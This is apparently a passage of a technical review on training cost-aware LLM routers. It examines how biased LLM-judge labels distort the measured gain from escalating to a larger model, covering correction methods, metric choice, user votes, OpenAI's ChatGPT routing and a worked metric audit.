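The team also trained a reference router on trusted labels for all 4,500 training queries. They present the results as curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the benefit.

The constant shift subtracts the judge's average error from every judge label. Zhang and colleagues conclude from its failure that the judge's bias varies between queries. They are probably right, because with a constant bias the judge's labels would rank queries correctly without any correction. But the test is unfair to the constant shift because it compares routers that escalate the same number of queries. Only the ranking of queries matters in that comparison, and subtracting a constant barely changes the ranking.

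Correcting the judge's labels would help an operator with a fixed threshold *w* more. On HealthBench, the judge's labels put the larger model's advantage about 0.47 higher on average than the trusted labels did, on a judge scale of −1 to 1. With a fixed threshold, a router trained on the judge's labels would send far too many queries to the larger model.

The 0.47 depends on how the team converted rubric points to the judge's scale. They multiplied the trusted gains by a constant that gave them the same variance as the judge's labels. Without this step, Meta-Router had no significant advantage over the router trained only on trusted labels, probably because when rubric gains are many points and judge labels never exceed 1, *Δ(q)* makes up nearly all of *m(q)* and is just as hard to estimate. An operator who rescales the gains must also multiply *w* by the same constant.

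Meta-Router stayed ahead when the team used 100 numbers per query instead of 50. With XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, the R-learner did best, although the gains were generally smaller than with random forests. The team also tested 676 questions from PRBench, a set of law and finance questions with expert-written rubrics, using 50 to 150 trusted labels. There, the doubly robust learner beat the simpler routers, but the R-learner had no clear advantage over them. An operator should therefore try both learners on trusted labels kept out of training.

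The PRBench results are weaker evidence about combining many judge labels with a few trusted ones. The paper implies that the test set again had 500 queries, which would leave only 176 for training, at most 126 of them with judge labels.

### One model behind both kinds of label

In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini produced both the trusted labels and the judge's labels. For the trusted labels, it scored each answer separately against the physicians' rubric, with an ideal answer for reference, and gave no credit for partly meeting a criterion. For the judge's labels, it compared the two answers without the rubric or the ideal answer and chose the better one using general criteria such as accuracy, completeness and tone.

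The experiment therefore tests a change of instructions more than a change of judge. It shows that a router can learn to predict GPT-5-mini's rubric scores from a small number of them and many of its cheaper preferences, which is useful when rubrics are scarce. The experiment doesn't show that the router matches physicians' own ratings. If GPT-5-mini misses a medical error both with and without the rubric, *Δ(q)* won't include the mistake, and the test won't reveal it because GPT-5-mini also produced the test labels.

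The order of the answers may have contributed to the difference between the labels. The instructions were to return 1 if the first answer was better, and Zhang and colleagues used the returned number directly as Gemini's gain. This implies that Gemini's answer always came first, so any bias toward the first answer would have favored Gemini.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that validation by experts would have been better. They support their labels by citing the HealthBench study, in which GPT-4.1 used the rubrics and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. GPT-4.1's F1 score was 0.709, where 1 is perfect agreement. But that result is for a different model deciding whether answers met individual criteria. Landesberg's results show that a judge can agree fairly well with a reference overall and still be poor at comparing two answers to the same query.

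In another version of the experiment, Grok 4 Fast supplied the preferences, while GPT-5-mini's rubric scores remained the trusted labels in training and testing. Meta-Router again did best, especially with few trusted labels, so the correction can also work when different models produce the two kinds of label.

Human labels have a similar problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with fallible human raters measures its agreement with those raters, not its accuracy. The paper gives a correction for cases where the raters' error rates are known and their errors are unrelated to the judge's. When one model produces both kinds of label, the errors are probably related.

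### Why the queries must overlap

Meta-Router can estimate *Δ(q)* only for kinds of query that have some chance of getting either label, a condition statisticians call overlap, or positivity. Suppose all of an operator's trusted labels are for multiple-choice law exams and all the judge's labels are for open-ended contract questions. The operator can measure the gain under each source, but can't tell how much of the difference comes from the judge and how much from the questions. A prediction model will still produce a value of *Δ(q)* for contract questions, based only on their resemblance to exam questions.

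This mismatch is likely when the trusted labels come from answer keys, since operators mostly use judges for questions that have none. The HealthBench experiment didn't test this case, because its random split meant that the trusted labels and the judge's labels covered the same kinds of query.

For data with partial overlap, Zhang and colleagues suggest, as future work, keeping all the trusted labels but only the judge labels for queries that resemble those with trusted labels. This would avoid unsupported corrections, but it would leave the router with no training data for the kinds of query that were dropped. It is better to plan ahead and draw the queries for expert review at random from real traffic. For a new subject, Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with the judge's labels and adding trusted ones over time. They warn that without any trusted labels in a subject, no current method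 can align the router with the trusted standard.

They also suggest sending experts the queries on which the router is least certain or its predicted gain is close to the threshold. This could make better use of the experts' time, but the operator should still select some of the other queries at random, or the overlap will disappear.

An LLM judge can also label the queries that already have trusted labels, usually for a small fraction of what the experts cost. The operator can then train a model directly on the difference between the two labels, without a propensity score. Zhang and colleagues had both labels for all 5,000 conversations but used only one per training query in Meta-Router, so they didn't compare the two approaches. Their method is more clearly needed for correcting something like old user votes, which an operator can't collect again for new queries. Even with both labels,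 the trusted ones have to cover every kind of query that the router will receive.

### Correcting an average

Most methods for correcting a judge estimate one number, such as a model's success rate. Lee and colleagues use the judge's two error rates to correct for its mistakes. In their example, the judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Subtracting 0.30 from the judged pass rate and dividing by 0.60 recovers the true success rate, so 66% becomes 60% and 84% becomes 90%.

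The correction changes the estimated number of right answers but none of the individual labels. If the weaker model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge passes 540 of those answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, the correction lowers the estimate from 660 to 600. It doesn't identify any of the 180 wrong labels, so a router trained on the labels would learn exactly what it would have learned without the correction.

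A simpler correction subtracts the judge's average error on a trusted sample. If the judge passes 66% of the weaker model's answers, and its pass rate on the sample is 6 points too high, the estimate is 60%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method, called prediction-powered inference, is more precise in large samples than Lee and colleagues' correction, which uses the judge's error rates. But prediction-powered inference needs a representative sample. If the sample contained only the stronger model's answers, for which the judge's pass rate is 6 points too low, the estimate for the weaker model would be 72%. Lee and colleagues' correction would still give 60%, as long as the judge's error rates were the same for both models.

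Neither method removes the need for trusted labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calculates that adding a judge whose scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with people's is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many trusted labels. With that judge, 200 trusted labels would estimate an average about as precisely as 300 would without it. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough to make their corrected estimate more precise than an average of the same number of human labels.

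An operator can also correct the average gain separately for each kind of query, which means using a *Δ* that is constant within each kind. Since the best routers learn little beyond which model is better at each subject, a table of corrected gains by subject might work nearly as well as a trained router. But each subject needs enough trusted labels. With a standard deviation of 0.6, keeping the typical error in each gain at 0.06 would take about 100 trusted labels per subject, or 2,000 for twenty subjects. Meta-Router could need fewer if the judge makes similar errors on related subjects.

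Any of these corrections can fail if the operator reuses it for a different model. On Fiedler's biology questions, Mistral Large's labels wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, and correcting both models with the same error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points. Shared rates divide the measured gap by a single number, about 0.38 here, so they enlarge a gap in the wrong direction instead of reversing it.

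With separate error rates for each model, the estimate was close to zero, but the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A version of prediction-powered inference with separate trusted labels for each model did better. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8.

*Δ(q)* is likewise specific to one judge and one pair of models. If an operator replaces the smaller model with one that leaves out more caveats, a judge that tends to miss omissions, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the tests by Li and colleagues, will overrate the new model. The old *Δ(q)* won't account for that, so the operator will need trusted labels for the new model's answers.

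## Choosing the labelling metric for a deployment

A judge can mismeasure the larger model's gain over the smaller one by a wide margin without sending any query to the wrong model. The operator sends a query to the larger model when the gain exceeds *w*, the value placed on the extra cost. An error in the measured gain therefore changes the decision only when *w* lies between the measured gain and the true one.

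Suppose a program needs answers to 500 multiple-choice queries and will read only the chosen letter, so exact match is the right metric. The larger model's gain is 16 points by the judge's scores and 29 by exact match, which are roughly the MMLU gains in Garg and Sagtani's study. The operator sets *w* at 0.20, so each extra call to the larger model costs as much as a fifth of a right answer is worth. By the judge's scores, the gain is too small to justify that cost, so all 500 queries stay on the smaller model. By exact match, sending them to the larger model would produce 145 more right answers at a cost equal to the value of 100. Using the judge's labels therefore loses a net benefit worth 45 right answers.

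The loss on each misrouted query is the absolute difference between the true gain and *w*, so it doesn't depend directly on the size of the judge's error.

| *w* | Choice under the judge | Choice under exact match | Net loss on 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Larger | Larger | 0 |
| 0.17 | Smaller | Larger | 60 |
| 0.20 | Smaller | Larger | 45 |
| 0.28 | Smaller | Larger | 5 |
| 0.35 | Smaller | Smaller | 0 |

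At the illustrative prices, escalation costs an extra 1.44 cents, so at a *w* of 0.20 a right answer is worth 7.2 cents and the 45 lost answers are worth $3.24. The two metrics lead to different choices only if a right answer is worth between about 5 and 9 cents. With the MedQA gains (50.7 points by the judge and 40.4 by exact match), that range is 2.8 to 3.6 cents, and the mistake is escalating too much.

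The choice of metric can also matter for one pair of models and very little for another. Between Garg and Sagtani's two largest models, the gain on MMLU is 3.8 points by the judge and 5.1 by exact match, and on MedQA it is 4.4 and 4.9. The two gains on each benchmark are so close that few values of *w* fall between them. Garg and Sagtani think the largest model's gains do not justify its response time, which is 3.8 times as long, and the exact-match gains are unlikely to persuade many operators otherwise.

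If a judge understates every gain by the same factor, the operator can keep the judge's labels and lower the threshold by that factor. In the example, 16 is 55% of 29, so a threshold of 0.11 on the judge's scale is equivalent to one of 0.20. This adjustment fails when the factor varies between subjects, as it did between mathematics and law in Fiedler's tests.

### Answers that a program uses

When software uses an answer directly, the label should record whether the answer works for that use. This can be checked by running generated code against tests, running a database query and comparing the results, or checking a letter or number by exact match. A judge that overlooks small mistakes is a poor substitute for these checks, because such mistakes often make an answer unusable to a program.

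RouterWorld, by Li and colleagues, includes a separate judge prompt for each of six kinds of task. Every prompt produces a pass or a fail, but the standards for passing are quite different.

| Task | Reference answer supplied | Notable instructions to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code | No | Partly correct code may pass if it solves the core problem; hardcoded answers fail |
| Open questions | Yes | Ignore the reasoning and accept answers with the same meaning |
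| Multiple choice | Yes | Ignore the reasoning and compare the final answer |
| SQL (database queries) | Yes | Ignore details such as rounding or removing duplicates; partly correct queries may pass |
| Tool calls | Yes | Accept small differences in format, including in the tool's name |
| Personal chat | No | Check relevance, tone, boundaries and harm, and don't be too strict |

Li and colleagues wanted a verdict that approximates whether a user would accept an answer or reject it and ask again. The leniency is reasonable for that purpose. A person who asks for a database query can add a missing instruction to remove duplicates, but a billing program that runs the query as written may count some invoices twice.

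A lenient metric can also hide most of the gain from routing to the larger model. Suppose the smaller model writes a fully correct query 60% of the time and a nearly correct one 25% of the time, while the larger model's rates are 80% and 10%. If only fully correct queries count, the gain is 20 points. If nearly correct queries count too, the models succeed 85% and 90% of the time, and the gain is 5 points.

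For agents, which work over many steps, the natural score is whether they completed the task, and the cost has to cover the whole task too. RouterWorld includes simulated household chores, online shopping and office work. On the household chores, GPT-OSS-20B took a median of 50 steps and the much larger Qwen3-235B took 18. Across all three kinds of task, Qwen completed 60% and GPT-OSS 39%. Qwen took 4.6 times as long to write each token but only 1.3 times as long to finish a typical task (16.4 seconds against 12.7). An operator who calculated *w* from the price or speed of a single call would therefore badly overestimate the cost of escalating. However, those times don't support the paper's conclusion that the largest model was also the most efficient.

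### When a judge is the best option

An LLM judge is often the only affordable metric for open-ended queries, and a router trained without those queries would have little basis for routing much of its traffic.

Better labels must also save more than they cost. In the multiple-choice example, a router trained on the judge's labels wastes about 0.65 cents per query, and exact match removes that loss at almost no cost. Without an answer key, however, an expert would have to score both models' answers. If the expert scored 500 queries at an assumed dollar per query, the operator would need about 77,000 further queries to recover the $500. A service expecting fewer queries would do better to keep the judge's labels, or to buy fewer expert labels and use them to correct the judge's, as Meta-Router does.

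Judges can be useful even where an answer key exists, because they can recognize a right answer that a parser can't read. In RouterWorld, the judge receives the reference answer for four of the six kinds of task. To check the judge, six annotators with PhD-level training labeled 150 answers without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with their majority on 92%. The published precision and recall imply that in about 10 of the 12 disagreements, the judge failed an answer that the annotators passed. If its error rates were the same for both models, a judge like this would measure a 29-point gain as about 25 points. That distortion is far smaller than the one on MMLU.

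That check provides little evidence about the tasks where an operator most needs a judge, because the annotators skipped cases they couldn't label with confidence, such as subjective chat and long programs that someone would have to run. The 150 answers also covered 12 datasets and seven models, an average of fewer than two per combination, which is too few to show whether the judge was harsher on some models than on others.

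### Chat and user votes

In casual conversation, pleasing the user is a large part of the objective, and some users want a short reply while others want the reasoning. User votes are therefore a sensible metric for chat, and they can be used to score routers as well as models.

*RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) describes a public website where a user enters a query and chooses a cost limit. Each router recommends one model within that limit, and the two most recommended models answer the query. The user sees both answers in random order, without the models' names, costs or response times, and picks one of four verdicts: the first answer wins, the second wins, they tie, or both are bad.

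A router gets 1 point if it recommended the winning model and 0 if it recommended the losing one. Routers that recommended either model get 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a verdict of "both bad". Routers that recommended any other model get no score. Suppose nine of 19 routers recommend model A, six recommend model B, and four recommend models that aren't shown. If the user prefers B, the six routers that recommended it score 1, the nine that recommended A score 0, and the other four get no score.

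This avoids crediting or blaming a router for an answer nobody read, but it also means the site mostly tests popular choices. If only one router recommends an excellent specialist model, it gets no credit for doing so. Lai and colleagues report each router's participation rate for this reason. They first test a new router on past votes, which have the same problem because they cover only models that earlier routers recommended.

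The points also don't reflect savings within the cost limit. If a cheap model ties with an expensive one, the routers that chose them each get 0.5, even though one choice cost less. An operator who wants routing labels from such votes should score the larger model's gain as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and compare the average with *w*. Under that rule, a tie and a "both bad" verdict count equally against escalating, though frequent "both bad" verdicts suggest that the pool needs a better model.

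By June 8, 2026, the site had only 109 votes. The 19 routers' win rates ranged from 18% to 80%, but these are mostly noise. For example, EquiRouter's 64% would result from 16 wins in 25 comparisons, and a router with an even chance of winning each comparison would do at least that well about 11% of the time. Lai and colleagues present the ranking as a first snapshot. It does not yet show whether routers that do well on benchmarks also please users.

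### When users can't check the facts

Votes are a poor metric for medical, legal or financial advice, because the person asking usually can't tell whether the answer is right. If two answers to the contract question look equally professional and only one mentions the missing signature, users will vote on tone, length or how welcome the verdict is. The measured gain could then be close to zero even if the true gain was large, and collecting more votes wouldn't change that. Garg and Sagtani's judge passed confident medical answers that gave the wrong answer letter, and there is little reason to expect patients to do better.

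An expert rubric suits this kind of work, especially if it also lists the mistakes that would make an answer dangerous. Writing one for each query takes time, but the operator can then use it to score every model's answer, including those from models released later. If experts rate individual answers instead, the operator has to collect new ratings for each new model. The operator still needs to check that the person or LLM judge applies the rubric correctly to both models' answers.

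It also helps to measure factual errors separately. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports such a test on financial, medical and legal prompts. Compared with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, cut the share of answers containing a factual error by about 62%, and GPT-5.6 Sol cut it by 68%.

These percentages make the two newer models look further apart than they are. If a quarter of the older model's answers contained an error, the error rates would be 9.5% for Luna and 8% for Sol, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. Even if all of the older model's answers contained an error, the gain would be only 6 points. With a 1.5-point gain and an extra cost of 1.44 cents per answer, escalation would pay only if avoiding an error were worth at least 96 cents. Avoiding an error is easily worth that much in an answer about a drug dose, but it may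 not be in one about the history of income tax. The measure also counts a wrong date the same as a dangerous dose, so the operator may want to count potentially harmful errors separately.

### When the answer and the explanation both matter

A mathematics tutor has to reach the right answer and explain it clearly. One option is to assign each a value in money. Suppose a right answer is worth 6 cents and a clear explanation 4 cents, and the larger model is 5 points better on correctness and 30 points better on clarity. Escalation then gains 0.3 cents from correctness and 1.2 cents from clarity. The total of 1.5 cents just exceeds the extra cost of 1.44 cents, though neither gain would justify escalation alone.

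Adding the two values assumes that a clear explanation is worth something even when the answer is wrong. For a student, it is probably harmful, since it teaches the mistake. In that case, an answer should pass only if it is both right and clear, and the operator has to combine the two scores for each answer before averaging. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and clear 80% of the time. If the first model's unclear answers are also its wrong ones, 80% of its answers are both right and clear, but if the second model's wrong answers are all clear, only 60% of its answers are both. Averaging the two scores separately would show no gain from routing to the first model instead of the second, although doing so raises the pass rate by 20 points.

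### The signals OpenAI used

Commercial services rarely describe how they train their routers, but OpenAI outlined its method when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the query needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness.

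Model switching, user preferences and measured correctness cover different parts of the objective. When a user switches to the reasoning model after a weak answer, that is good evidence that the query needed it. But users switch only if they notice the weakness, and some switch because they are tired of waiting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to expect faster products to be better, which would push both switching and preferences toward the fast model. Measured correctness can counteract this if there is something to check the answer against and the measure is given enough weight. For example, if the fast model's medical answers read well but contain more errors, switching and preferences may still favor it.

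OpenAI has since removed most of that router from ordinary chat. On December 11, 2025, it stopped automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that users could still turn on the old automatic mode in a settings menu. In August, OpenAI gave the Plus and Pro plans a single model for both quick and deeper answers, with a slider for reasoning time. This resembles the system card's plan to merge the separate models into one.

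As of October 2026, the user's plan and slider setting determine most of what the router used to decide. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, most paid plans use GPT-6 Sol, and the free and Go plans use GPT-6 Luna. On Plus and Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the fastest setting no longer switches to deeper thinking for complex requests, even if the user asks it to think harder, though ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes the same rule for large organizations and universities, except in workspaces set up for medical routing. On the Business plan, ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically, unless users turn this off.

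Automatic model selection is returning for agents. *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reports that OpenAI's "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, will pick a model for each task and can use several on one job. Because users may never read the intermediate answers, votes on individual replies would be of little use as labels. It would be better to score the finished task.

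### Auditing a metric before using it

An operator can run a fairly inexpensive audit to find out whether the choice of metric matters for a particular service. The operator first takes a random sample of real queries and scores both models' answers twice, once with the proposed labelling metric and once with the most trustworthy alternative available. Both metrics must score the same answers, or chance differences between a model's attempts at a query will look like disagreements between the metrics.

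The next step is to count how often the two metrics give each combination of labels. The table shows these counts for the earlier example of 500 multiple-choice queries. The counts are invented, but they produce the same gains of 16 and 29 points.

| | Judge passes only the larger | Judge sees no difference | Judge passes only the smaller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the larger is right | 90 | 70 | 10 | 170 |
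| Both right or both wrong | 28 | 257 | 20 | 305 |
| Only the smaller is right | 2 | 13 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 120 | 340 | 40 | 500 |

The labels differ on 143 queries, or 29%. The overall gains differ by only 13 points because many of the disagreements cancel out.

Someone then has to read the answers behind the disagreements, starting with the 80 queries in the top row where the judge missed the larger model's advantage. The judge either failed the larger model's right answer or passed the smaller model's wrong one, and the two errors have different remedies. If it mostly failed right answers, the cause may be a rubric that penalizes short answers or a length cap that cuts answers off. If it mostly passed wrong ones, it probably needs a reference answer or more knowledge of the subject. Counting the two errors separately for each model shows whether the judge grades one model more harshly.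 Some disagreements will come from errors in the answer key.

Sorting the same queries by subject shows which disagreements cost anything. Here *w* is again 0.20.

| Subject | Queries | Gain by exact match | Gain by judge | Choice under exact match | Choice under judge | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 150 | 50 points | 28 points | Larger | Larger | 0 |
| Law | 150 | 27 | 13 | Larger | Smaller | 10 |
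| History | 200 | 15 | 9 | Smaller | Smaller | 0 |

When the router chooses by subject, following the judge loses the equivalent of 10 right answers over the 500 queries, compared with 45 when the operator makes one choice for all of them. The judge understates the gain most in mathematics, but this loses no right answers. The loss comes from law, where at 7.2 cents per right answer the mistake costs about $1,440 per million queries. The operator can compare that with the price of better labels for law alone.

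The operator should be careful with results from small groups. With a standard deviation of 0.6 per query, the typical error in a gain measured on 150 queries is about 5 points, and the exact-match gain in law is only 7 points above the threshold. It would be wise to score a few hundred more law queries before paying for new labels.

If prices change, the operator can reuse the table without rescoring anything. Suppose the price gap halves and *w* falls to 0.10. The judge's labels now lead to the right choice in law but the wrong one in history, where queries stay on the smaller model even though the true gain is 15 points. The loss happens to be 10 right answers again.

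The audit compares labels, but the operator needs to know how well the finished router works. To find out, they can train a router on each set of labels and score each router on something as close as possible to the deployment objective. For the contract assistant, that might be whether a lawyer later had to correct the advice. In this invented result for 1,000 new queries, the last column subtracts 0.20 for each escalation.

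| Policy | Right answers | Queries escalated | Right answers minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the smaller model | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Router trained on the judge's labels | 680 | 300 | 620 |
| Router trained on trusted labels | 760 | 600 | 640 |
| Always the larger model | 790 | 1,000 | 590 |

When cost is counted, both routers beat either model alone, and training on the trusted labels is worth another 20 right answers per 1,000 queries. If cost were left out, the larger model would rank first.

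Garg and Sagtani propose a different measure, which divides a router's pass rate by the share of queries that at least one model passes. By their figures, always using the smallest model would score 0.61 and always using the largest would score 0.81. The measure ignores cost. It also can't be used to check the quality of the judge's labels, because both numbers in the ratio come from those labels.

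An operator who changes the metric or the threshold after seeing the test results needs new queries for the next test. Otherwise the winning version may be the one that happened to suit the first 1,000 queries.
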